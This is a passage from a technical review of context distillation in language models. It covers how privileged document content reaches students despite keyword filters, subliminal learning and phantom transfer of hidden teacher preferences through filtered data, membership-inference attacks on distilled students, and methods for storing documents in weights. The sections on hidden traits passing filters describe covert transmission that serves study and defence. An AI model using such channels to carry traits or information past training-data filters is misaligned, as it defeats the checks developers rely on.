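The sentence with the figure and the sentence with the method both draw on the manual, and neither mentions it. They differ in whether the student could have worked them out from the question. Robert and Qader propose this as the general criterion, calling privileged information safe if the student can reconstruct it from what it has at test time. A list of words can't apply that criterion. Searching for the manual's figures would catch "4,000", but it would miss "the plant needs two seals a year", which uses the figure without stating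 it. If the aim were to store the manual in the student, the sentence about 4,000 hours would be worth keeping.

### Token scores leave no teacher text to filter

In on-policy distillation the teacher generates no text, so a filter on teacher text has nothing to check. Suppose the student generates a sentence that gives a seal's rated life as 3,000 hours, when the manual gives 4,000. Treat each figure as one token. The probability of 3,000 is 0.5 under the student and 0.02 under the teacher, which has the manual. The probability of 4,000 is 0.1 under the student and 0.9 under the teacher. Under forward KL, training pushes the student's raw score for 4,000 up by 0.8 and its score for 3,000 down by 0.48. This moves the manual's figure into the student's weights even though the figure appears nowhere in the training text.

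Some methods score only the token the student wrote. They also move the student toward the figure, but more slowly. Here 3,000 gets a log ratio of −3.2, and 4,000 gets +2.2 on the one attempt in ten where the student writes it. Filtering the student's responses wouldn't help much, since they contain only its own guesses. A developer could instead remove certain tokens from the loss, but would have to know which ones, and "4,000" is an ordinary number.

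### Subliminal learning

The best-known evidence that filtered data can still carry something from the teacher is *subliminal learning*, which Cloud and colleagues reported in July 2025. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the usual procedure:

1. Give the teacher a system prompt saying, for example, that it loves cats.
2. Ask it to continue short sequences of three-digit numbers.
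3. Discard every answer that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers.
4. Fine-tune a copy of the original model on the remaining answers, without the system prompt.
5. Ask this student what its favourite animal is.

The student often names the teacher's animal. This filter is much stricter than a list of banned words because it lets through only numbers. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, but for only four animals in the open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

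Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, point out that this is context distillation on questions unrelated to the context. They use this to show that, in theory, the filtered-looking data identifies the hidden prompt. Write $c^*$ for the teacher's prompt and $c$ for a guess at it. If the original model $p$ has the guess in its input, its average loss on the teacher's answers to a question $x$ is

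$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p(\cdot \mid c^*, x)}\big[-\ln p(y \mid c, x)\big] = H\big(p(\cdot \mid c^*, x)\big) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot \mid c^*, x) \,\|\, p(\cdot \mid c, x)\big)$$

The entropy $H$ doesn't depend on the guess, and the KL term is zero when the guess is right. Under mild conditions, no other prompt does as well. The argument assumes unlimited, unfiltered data, and nobody can search all possible prompts, so Hu and colleagues built an approximate search and ran it on 10,000 number sequences at a time. It recovered a prompt naming the teacher's animal in 18 of 20 runs. For one teacher prompted to love cats, it produced a prompt about an enthusiastic assistant with "a profound love for cats", which has the gist of the original but not its wording.

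Cloud and colleagues found no transfer when teacher and student came from different base models, such as GPT-4.1 and a Qwen model. Their explanation is that when both start from the same weights, training the student on any of the teacher's outputs tends to move it towards the teacher. In self-distillation, the teacher and student always start from the same weights.

### The dispute over LoRA and matching prompts

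Nief and colleagues argued in June 2026 that the effect is an artifact of how researchers trained the students. Most had used LoRA adapters, whose *rank* limits the number of independent directions in which each weight matrix can change. In their experiments at one fixed learning rate, transfer was strongest at middle ranks (8 for cats, 64 for eagles and wolves). It disappeared when they fine-tuned all the weights.

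They also found that the teacher's preference shows up in the student only when the prompts used in training and in use are similar. They trained a student on numbers generated by a teacher with a preference for wolves, using a system prompt that identified the student as ChatGPT. With that prompt, the student named wolves in up to 97.9% of answers. With Qwen's standard prompt instead, the rate was at most 1.0%, compared with 8.9% for the untrained model.

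The claim about LoRA hasn't held up. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) showed in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* that low ranks need a higher learning rate. Once they tuned the rate separately for each rank, transfer no longer peaked at middle ranks and was strongest at the lowest. With 25,800 sequences from a cat-loving teacher, a student with a rank-1 adapter named cats 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student. With 500,000 sequences, full fine-tuning also transferred the preference strongly. Repeating a smaller set didn't substitute for more data, since students with high-rank adapters were still behind after 40 passes through 10,000 examples.

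Full fine-tuning makes subliminal learning much less efficient but doesn't prevent it. Feng and colleagues suggest that a preference is a simple change to the model, and that restricting the training favours simple changes. The finding about matching prompts still stands, because their tests used the same system prompt in training and evaluation. That finding offers little reassurance about distillation from privileged context, where developers usually want the student's training prompt to resemble the one used in deployment.

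### What probabilities add to the text

Most of these experiments trained the student on the teacher's text. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) compared this with training on the teacher's probabilities. The researchers trained a teacher to predict the outputs of a small, randomly generated neural network, a task it could not have seen before. The teacher then continued lists of words and answered ordinary instructions. The researchers removed digits and task-related words from this text and from the probabilities used as targets.

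The predictions of the student trained on those probabilities explained 38% of the variation in the network's outputs, compared with 92% for the teacher and 27% for a simple linear formula. The predictions of the student trained on the teacher's words explained none of it, though that student learned the answer format. The probabilities therefore carried much more information about the network than the text did, even after the researchers filtered both.

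Students also picked up a conditional habit from one group of teachers, which answered in French whenever a prompt mentioned a woman's name. Students trained on the teachers' probabilities over 90,000 number sequences answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with women's names and never for prompts with men's names. Students trained only on the written numbers reached at most 17.0% on prompts with women's names, and that took 4.5 million sequences.

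Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) report the closest test to on-policy distillation in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. They fine-tuned a teacher on invented documents in which bears are people's favourite animal. The student, with only 160 million parameters, wrote continuations of unrelated documents, and the teacher scored every token. They screened the opening text and the student's continuations for bears and associated words, but the student still acquired the preference. In a related test, a few hundred distinct texts, reused many times, produced about 90% as much transfer as 20,000 texts.

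Much of the signal came from the teacher's probabilities for animal names. The target animal's words were among the teacher's ten most likely next tokens more than a hundred times as often as they were among the untuned model's, so the student learned about bears from probabilities for words that neither model had written. When Tang and colleagues removed 43 animal-name tokens from the loss, transfer fell sharply but stayed above the baseline. Some of the remaining tokens may have been related to bears, so this doesn't establish that the rest of the signal was unrelated to animals. Filtering the targets can still remove much of what a text filter misses, if the developer knows which words to remove.

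In this experiment the preference was in the teacher's weights, not its prompt. Feng and colleagues say it is unclear whether their results carry over to on-policy self-distillation.

### Transfer between different models

Later results conflict on whether the teacher and student must share a base model. *Beyond Owls* supports this condition. Dubiński and colleagues trained a Nemotron model on text from a Qwen teacher that was good at counting letters. The Nemotron model scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for a control, whereas a student from the teacher's own family had improved from 27.3% to as much as 59.8%. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer of three animal preferences between OLMo and Qwen in either direction.

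Tang and colleagues found transfer through numbers between different models, but it was usually weak. When teacher and student came from the same Pythia model, 97% of runs produced a student with a stronger preference than any control, with a median gain of 35 percentage points among those runs. Between Pythia and OLMo, 14% of runs did, with a median gain of 2.5 points. Transfer between different models was more common with on-policy scoring, which passed on the bear preference in 26 of 30 pairs. But when a 160-million-parameter teacher trained a 410-million-parameter student, removing animal names from the loss eliminated almost all of the transfer. On-policy transfer between models may therefore depend mainly on ordinary probabilities for relevant words, which any student with a compatible vocabulary can learn from.

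Ordinary prose can also carry a preference from one model to another. In *phantom transfer*, a teacher with a hidden preference answers everyday instructions, and researchers remove the answers that refer to the subject of that preference. *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (2026) describes transfer between model families such as Gemma and GPT, even when the filters used language models that were told what to look for. The paper also shows that the preference can be detected from simple numerical representations of the text's meaning. This suggests that the prose contains faint clues, which would explain why students from other families can pick up the preference.

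### A preference is not a document

None of these experiments shows a document passing through unrelated data. A student that learns its teacher's preference for cats from numbers hasn't learned the teacher's prompt. Picking one animal out of fifty takes less than six bits of information, while picking one four-digit figure takes about thirteen. A manual has many figures, and the student must connect each one with the right question.

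Students can also learn an inexact version of what gets past the filter. Zhao and Zhong (2026) found in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* that students sometimes develop a preference similar to the teacher's but not the same. Nief and colleagues noticed that students of wolf-loving teachers often chose wolverines. An inexact preference is still recognisable as a preference, but if a student gives a slightly different figure for the seal's rated life, its answer is wrong.

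The random neural network experiment is the best evidence that unrelated text can carry detailed information. But the teacher had learned that task from 50,000 examples, and the student recovered only part of it after 20 passes through about 260,000 texts. Distilling a manual is far more direct, because the questions are about the manual and the teacher assigns higher probabilities to the manual's figures. Subliminal learning is a reason to distrust filters, but it is weak evidence of how well a student stores documents.

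### Working out which records the teacher saw

A keyword filter also does little to hide which records a developer used. Lu and colleagues' membership attack looks for places where the student is unusually confident compared with models that never trained on a given record. The main version assumes that the attacker already has the record and its reference answer, can sample from the student, and can look up the student's probabilities for chosen tokens. It also assumes that the attacker knows the base model, the teacher and the training settings, and has similar data for training comparison models.

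Lu and colleagues measure success by AUROC, the chance that the attack ranks a randomly chosen training record above one that wasn't used. Guessing gives 0.5. Their attack averaged 0.875 across fifteen students trained on mathematics, medical questions or programming. The strongest existing attack on each student averaged 0.614 when it used the student's probability for the reference answer, and 0.826 when applied to text newly sampled from the student, so most of the improvement comes from using the sampled text.

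At a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of records not used in training, the attack caught 47% of training records on average. The share of flags that are correct depends on how common training records are among the candidates. In the tests, half the candidates were training records, so nearly every flag was correct. If only one candidate in a hundred were, about two flags in three would be wrong.

Withholding token probabilities helps but isn't enough, since a version of the attack that uses only the student's text still averaged 0.75. In one comparison on mathematics, a self-distilled student revealed less than a student with a larger teacher, though the attack became more accurate on both as training continued.

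Li and Wang (2026) studied self-distillation specifically in *OP-Print* and had much less success. They trained three Qwen3 models on 500 problems each time and tried to tell these problems from 500 others. With access to the model's probabilities both with and without the reference solution, their better attack scored between 0.57 and 0.61. With text alone, the range was 0.55 to 0.58. Guessing would usually score within about 0.04 of 0.5 on samples of this size, so the signal is real but weak. Li and Wang chose not to train comparison models, which Lu and colleagues found valuable, so these results don't show that self-distillation is safe.

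Li and Wang leave defences to future work. Lu and colleagues tested two defences on Qwen3-1.7B with a larger teacher. The first trains a LoRA adapter. The second, DP-LoRA, also limits each record's influence on an update and adds random noise. Each cell gives the change in the student's test score, in points, followed by the attack's AUROC.

| Training | Mathematics | Medical questions | Programming |
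|---|---|---|---|
| All weights | +5.00, 0.916 | +3.98, 0.967 | +0.57, 0.847 |
| LoRA | +2.50, 0.646 | +2.46, 0.787 | +0.14, 0.659 |
| DP-LoRA | +1.67, 0.490 | +0.04, 0.504 | +0.07, 0.510 |

DP-LoRA reduced the attack to guessing, but on medical questions it also removed almost all the benefit of training. It is hard to judge how much benefit was lost in mathematics, because the test has 30 problems with eight attempts at each, so the gain of 1.67 points is four more correct answers out of 240. LoRA had the opposite effect on subliminal learning, where low-rank adapters made transfer stronger, so a developer can't assume that a restriction that hides individual records will also block a general preference.

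### Testing the student instead of the text

Filters can't detect whether a student relies on the document, so someone has to test the student. In a *closed-book test*, the student answers questions without the document. This measures whether the student can answer, but not where the answer came from.

A developer could settle that by changing the seal's life to 4,600 hours in one copy of the manual, training a student from each copy, and asking both students the same question. If their answers differ in the same way as the manuals, the figure came from the manual. This requires a second training run and tests only the facts someone thought to change.

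An easier option is to check whether the student produces facts found only in the source document, such as an invented part number or an event from after the model's original training. If it does, it has stored something from the document. A student that produces none may still have learned the teacher's habit of stating figures, even though it can't know them without the document.

| Check | What it detects | Use so far |
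|---|---|---|
| Word filter | Mentions of the source | GATES, with no run that leaves it out |
| Closed-book test | Ability to answer without the source | GATES and most other studies of stored or reasoned answers |
| Altered document | Whether an answer came from the source | Snell and colleagues' altered facts come close; GATES has no such test |
| Facts found only in the source | Stored content | Shenfeld and colleagues' questions on the disasters of 2025; GATES has no such test |

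Snell and Shenfeld wanted their students to learn the facts, so they used these tests to measure success. The same tests could measure unwanted copying in a student that is only supposed to learn to reason.

The 50 questions in GATES's closed-book test come from documents that the tutor didn't use in training, because each document supplied only one question. The test therefore doesn't measure how much of the training documents the student stored, but it is well suited to detecting whether the student has picked up the tutor's habit. A student with that habit would answer some questions by stating a figure that appears in neither the question nor its own working, and reading its wrong answers would show how often this happens.

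## 2026: why on-policy training stores documents poorly

Prompt distillation and cartridges store a document, such as the pump manual, using questions and answers that a model writes about it. Writing them takes time for every new document, and in February 2026 two groups found ways to avoid this step.

### Skipping the questions

Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026), in *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, take both the privileged context and the training text from the document. Their method, DiSC, picks about five sentences from each document. The teacher processes each sentence with everything that comes before it, and the student processes the sentence alone. With $s_i$ for a chosen sentence, $d_{<i}$ for the text before it and $I$ for the set of chosen sentences, the loss is

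$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{|I|} \sum_{i \in I} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_T(s_i \mid d_{<i}) \,\|\, p_S(s_i)\big)$$

Neither model has to generate anything. One test used 5,000 invented news articles that contradicted what the models already knew. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered 15% of four-option questions about the articles correctly, worse than guessing, probably because it chose the outdated answers. DiSC raised this to 44%, and ordinary fine-tuning on the articles raised it to 41%. Fine-tuning also lowered the model's score on hard mathematics problems from 49.9 to 24.5, while DiSC lowered it only to 44.3. So DiSC preserved other abilities much better, but the student still got more than half the questions about the articles wrong. Some sentences may teach the student little, since a sentence like "It lasts 4,000 hours" doesn't identify the seal without the text before it.

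Doc-to-LoRA, a method from Charakorn and colleagues, moves the computation to an earlier stage by training a second network, a *hypernetwork*, on a large collection of documents. The hypernetwork learns to output the LoRA adapter that context distillation would produce, so a new document needs only one pass through it. On 100 reading-comprehension examples, the adapted model reached 87% of the score of a model with the passage in its input, and each update took about a tenth of a second. Distillation on 100 generated questions reached 65% and took over ten minutes per passage. Charakorn and colleagues expect ordinary distillation to outperform Doc-to-LoRA if it uses hundreds or thousands of questions.

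The hypernetwork can also handle long texts by making an adapter for each chunk and joining the adapters. Although it had trained on texts of at most 256 tokens, the model could nearly always recall a four-digit number hidden in 40,000 tokens of filler, five times the model's input limit. But recalling one number is much easier than recalling a manual.

### Sixty-four random codes

In November 2026, Cho, Jeon and Choo reported in *Adaptive-Policy Distillation* that on-policy context distillation stored documents less well than training on the teacher's text, although it had worked well for system prompts and written lessons. To find out why, they wrote a document with 64 lines of the form "The code for {key} is {code}". The codes were random, so a student could know them only by memorising the document. They varied the number of possible symbols from 2 to 62 and the length of the codes from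 2 to 128. Qwen3-1.7B was both teacher and student, but only the teacher had the document.

They trained students for up to 400 steps with each of the four combinations of text source (teacher or student) and KL divergence direction (forward or reverse). They then asked the students for each code without giving them the document.

The direction mattered first. With $z_a$ for the student's raw score for token $a$, the gradient of reverse KL is

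$$\frac{\partial D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_S \,\|\, p_T)}{\partial z_a} = p_S(a) \left[ \ln \frac{p_S(a)}{p_T(a)} - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_S \,\|\, p_T) \right]$$

The factor $p_S(a)$ makes the gradient vanish for tokens to which the student gives very low probability. Under forward KL, the push is the teacher's probability minus the student's, without this factor. Suppose only two tokens are possible, and the teacher, which has the manual, gives "4,000" a probability of 0.9.

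| Student's probability for "4,000" | Upward push, reverse KL | Upward push, forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| 0.001 | 0.009 | 0.90 |
| 0.00001 | 0.0001 | 0.90 |

Reverse KL works reasonably well when the student already assigns non-negligible probability to the right figure. Otherwise, there is almost no signal to start learning from, which slows learning but doesn't change its goal.

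The results of the code test matched the formula. For the easiest codes, students trained with forward KL reached their best accuracy within 100 steps, while students trained with reverse KL were still improving at step 400. With more possible symbols, each symbol became less likely under the student, and reverse KL increasingly failed. It made little difference whether the teacher or the student had written the text.

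With forward KL, whether the student or the teacher wrote the text began to matter for long codes. Suppose the code is ABCD and the student writes X first. The loss at the first position still pushes it towards A, but every later loss applies to text that begins with X, so the student gets no training on what follows A, AB or ABC. It has to learn the code one symbol at a time, from the start. If the teacher writes the text, all four symbols appear in order and the student can learn them together.

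Errors accumulate quickly over a long code. A student that gets each symbol right 90% of the time reaches the last symbol of a 64-symbol code without a mistake only about once in 760 attempts. Cho and colleagues compared 23-token and 64-token codes that were equally improbable under the untrained model. On-policy training with forward KL succeeded on the shorter codes but collapsed on the longer ones, while off-policy training still did well on the longer ones. When they made the 64-token codes easier to guess, on-policy training succeeded again.

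They say that the losses after X don't help the student learn the code. This may be slightly too strong, because a teacher with the document might still predict B after X, and the student could carry some of that over to the correct beginning. The collapse on long codes shows that any such benefit was too small to prevent it. On-policy training is supposed to give a student practice in recovering from its mistakes, but a student reciting a random code can't work out from the later symbols what the first one should have been.

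### The same comparison on real documents

Cho and colleagues then used twenty research papers from QASPER, a set of questions about papers on language processing, and twenty biomedical articles from BioASQ. They trained a separate model on each document. A large model wrote 600 to 1,300 training questions per document, and the model being trained answered them with the document in its input. A different model wrote about 100 test questions for each document.

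The table gives scores for Llama-3.1-8B on BioASQ. The model can list up to five answers to each question, and its score is 1 divided by the position of the first correct answer.

| Writer of the text | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| Student | 0.324 | 0.450 |
| Teacher, with new answers at every step | 0.310 | 0.464 |

Most of the weakness of on-policy distillation here comes from reverse KL. Switching to forward KL raised the on-policy score by 0.126, and having the teacher write the text added only another 0.014. On-policy training with forward KL did about as well as ordinary fine-tuning on the teacher's answers, which scored 0.446. This fits Shenfeld and colleagues' good results on facts about the disasters of 2025, since SDFT uses forward KL on the student's text. The weak on-policy loss in GATES used reverse KL, although GATES was meant to teach reasoning. BioASQ's test answers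 are single names or short terms, so the failure on long codes may matter more for documents that a student must recite at length.

### A gate that brings in the teacher

Adaptive-Policy Distillation (APD) tries to get the teacher's help only where the student lacks something from the document. At each position $t$, it measures the forward KL $\kappa_t$ and turns it into a gate between 0 and 1:

$$\kappa_t = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_T \,\|\, p_S), \qquad g_t = 1 - e^{-\kappa_t/\tau}$$

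The constant $\tau$ sets how large a disagreement has to be to open the gate. The gate then controls both the next token and the loss:

$$y_t \sim (1-g_t)\, p_S + g_t\, p_T, \qquad \mathcal{L}_t = (1-g_t)\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_S \,\|\, p_T) + g_t\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_T \,\|\, p_S)$$

In the two-token example, with $\tau = 0.3$ (the value used for Llama), $\kappa_t$ is 5.9 when the student gives "4,000" a probability of 0.001, and the gate is almost fully open. The token then comes from the teacher, and the loss is forward KL. Once the student's probability reaches 0.8, $\kappa_t$ is 0.04 and the gate falls to 0.12, so training is close to ordinary on-policy distillation. APD needs no answer key and takes about as much computing time as on-policy distillation, but the teacher has to stay in memory while the student generates text.

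The next table gives F1 scores on QASPER, which measure word overlap with a reference answer.

| Training | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.148 | 0.157 |
| On-policy, reverse KL | 0.390 | 0.302 |
| Off-policy, forward KL, fixed answers | 0.442 | 0.409 |
| Fine-tuning on the fixed answers | 0.485 | 0.373 |
| Off-policy, forward KL, new answers at every step | 0.515 | 0.430 |
| APD | 0.558 | 0.442 |
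| None, with the paper in the input | 0.764 | 0.701 |

APD scored higher than every other trained model on both datasets. Part of its lead over the older methods comes from sampling new text from the teacher throughout training. APD beat off-policy distillation that also samples this way by 0.012 to 0.043 across the four combinations of model and dataset.

Where the teacher intervenes matters. With a constant gate of 0.25 at every position, Llama scored 0.445 on BioASQ. It scored 0.444 with $\tau = 10$, which gave the teacher only 2% to 3% of the influence over the text but concentrated that influence where the two models disagreed most.

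### The gap that remains

Having the paper in the input raised Llama's F1 on QASPER by 0.616. APD recovered two thirds of that benefit without the paper, leaving a gap of 0.206. With Qwen3-8B it recovered about half.

More passes over the same questions may not close the gap. On BioASQ, Llama's score with APD was 0.486 after both ten and fifteen passes. Its score with off-policy distillation and new answers rose from 0.464 to 0.477 over the same period, so the gate may speed up learning more than it raises the final score. Prompt distillation had come within four points of retrieval, but it used about 30 training questions per test question, compared with roughly 6 to 13 here.

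The size of the gap also depends on who writes the test questions. On 62 questions that people had written about the QASPER papers, Llama scored 0.240 before training, 0.453 after APD, 0.471 after fine-tuning and 0.494 with the paper in its input. The sample is too small to rank the methods, but most of the gap disappears on these questions. The model-written questions may have tested finer details, because each had to name a specific entity, finding or value from the paper.

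Training on a single document also weakened the model's general abilities. On six general tests, Llama's average fell from 0.517 to 0.415 after APD on a QASPER paper, and to 0.444 after fine-tuning. Qwen lost at most 0.033 with any method.

### A name the student would never write

On-policy training can fail completely when the student never produces the words it is supposed to learn. Lazaridis, Bates and colleagues (*EDGE-OPD*, 2026) gave a teacher a short paragraph that identifies the assistant as "EdgeRunner AI". They used the sampled form of reverse KL, which scores only the tokens in the student's text. The student, Nemotron-3-Nano-4B, never used the name before training, so its text contained no instance of the name for the teacher to reinforce. After 100 steps of OPSD, the student still never used it.

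The remedy, *guided rollouts*, puts the paragraph in the student's input for half of the responses, then trains the student to produce the same text without the paragraph. The guided responses are in effect off-policy, because a model with the privileged context wrote them. Students trained this way gave the new name in 52% to 67% of answers to questions about who they were.

EDGE-OPD also restricts the loss to tokens that the privileged context makes more likely. It compares the teacher's probability for each token with and without the context, using the same kind of log ratio as Shen and colleagues, here called $e_t$, and keeps only tokens with positive $e_t$. The student didn't need this mask to learn the name, since guided rollouts alone gave the highest rate. But the mask helps locate what the student learns, because training only on tokens with positive $e_t$ taught the name, while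 training only on tokens with negative or near-zero $e_t$ did not.

On mathematics, the same positive mask lowered the score. The privileged context was a worked line of reasoning, which contained the answer about 90% of the time. The untrained model scored 53.1% on AIME 2025. Trained with the mask, it never scored above 39.2% and finished at 38.3%. Training only on tokens that the context hardly affected gave 58.3%. Lazaridis and colleagues suggest that the tokens whose probability the context raises most are the right ones to copy when the student should remember a name, but that on a mathematics problem they may state an answer before the student has worked it out. This can't fully explain the results, because training only on tokens the context made *less* likely also cut the final score, to 35.8%. Several of these results rest on a single training run.

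### Context, cache or weights

A model can use a document without storing it in its weights. *Where Should a Document Live* (Rakotonirina, Hardalov and colleagues, 2026) compares the alternatives on patient records, research papers, stories, financial reports and technical support notes. All the trained methods used off-policy training on the same model-written questions and answers. The table gives Qwen3-8B's average score over the five datasets when it had the right document in each form.

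| Where the document is | Average |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | 24.9 |
| In the input | 73.6 |
| In a compressed cache (Compaction) | 73.4 |
| In a trained cache (cartridge) | 70.6 |
| In a LoRA adapter | 64.5 |
| In small added network layers | 62.2 |
| In all the model's weights | 59.8 |

Compaction shrinks the document's KV cache so that the model's attention to it changes as little as possible. Both caches in the table are half the size of the original, which is a modest saving. At a hundredth of the size, Compaction's score on the patient records dropped from 87.7 to 46.5, while the cartridges' dropped only from 81.1 to 77.3.

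Cartridges also worked best when a search step retrieved several documents. The operator can load several caches one after another, but has to merge adapters into one set of weights. On the financial reports, merging the LoRA adapters from three retrieved passages cut the score from 34.5 to 4.9. However, cartridges lowered scores on general tests by about 6%, mostly in programming. Training all the weights also lowered these scores, but LoRA adapters did not.

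This may explain part of the gap that Cho and colleagues found, since they too updated the model's weights directly. On QASPER, with the same Qwen3-8B model, Rakotonirina and colleagues recovered 55% of the document's benefit by training all the weights and 83% with LoRA. The two groups used different questions and training settings, so their percentages are only roughly comparable. Testing whether APD stores more and does less damage with an adapter would require running it that way.

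### When the document changes

Documents go out of date, and a user may give the model a revised version. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Better Answers, Weaker Evidence Control*, tested in November whether on-policy distillation affects how a model uses a document in its input. Here both the student, Qwen3-4B-Base, and the teacher, a larger Qwen3 model, had the document. For each test question about a QASPER paper, the researchers changed the fact that determined the answer everywhere the paper mentioned it.

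A model shows *evidence bypass* when it answers correctly from the original paper and then gives the same answer after the paper has changed. The table gives percentages.

| Student | Correct, original paper | Correct, changed paper | Bypass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 49.0 | 44.5 | 20.1 |
| On-policy distillation, reverse KL | 52.4 | 39.2 | 35.8 |
| On-policy distillation, forward KL | 50.7 | 43.1 | 28.8 |
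| Paired documents (EP-OPD) | 51.9 | 42.7 | 25.9 |
| Teacher also shown the key passage | 60.6 | 52.6 | 14.8 |

Distillation made the student better at answering from the original papers but worse at responding to changes in them. When the researchers deleted the evidence, the student correctly declined to answer 14.4% of the time, down from 22.0% before distillation. Bypass rose by 20 points in the quarter of questions where the untrained student had most strongly favoured the original answer without seeing the paper, and by 5 points in the quarter where that preference was weakest. Similarly, a student that has stored the old pump manual might still answer 4,000 hours when given a new edition that lists 4,600.

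Xu and colleagues prove that when each question always comes with the same document, as in ordinary training data, a student that ignores the document can match one that uses it on every training example. Their remedy, EP-OPD, trains on each question with two documents that support different answers. An additional loss trains the student to prefer, by a set margin, the answer supported by the document it is given.

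The additional loss was essential. Distilling on the paired documents without it reduced bypass to 27.2%, but accuracy on the changed papers was 38.5%, slightly lower than with ordinary distillation. The student gave the old answer less often but was no better at finding the new one. So having only one document per question can't be the full explanation. Even with the additional loss, the student was less accurate on changed papers than before training.

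Privileged context gave the best result in the table. In that run, human annotators marked the exact passage that determined the answer, and only the teacher received that passage separately. Compared with the untrained model, the student became more accurate on both versions of the papers and had a lower bypass rate. Unlike a figure from a manual the student can't see, the passage was already in its input, so it could learn to find it.
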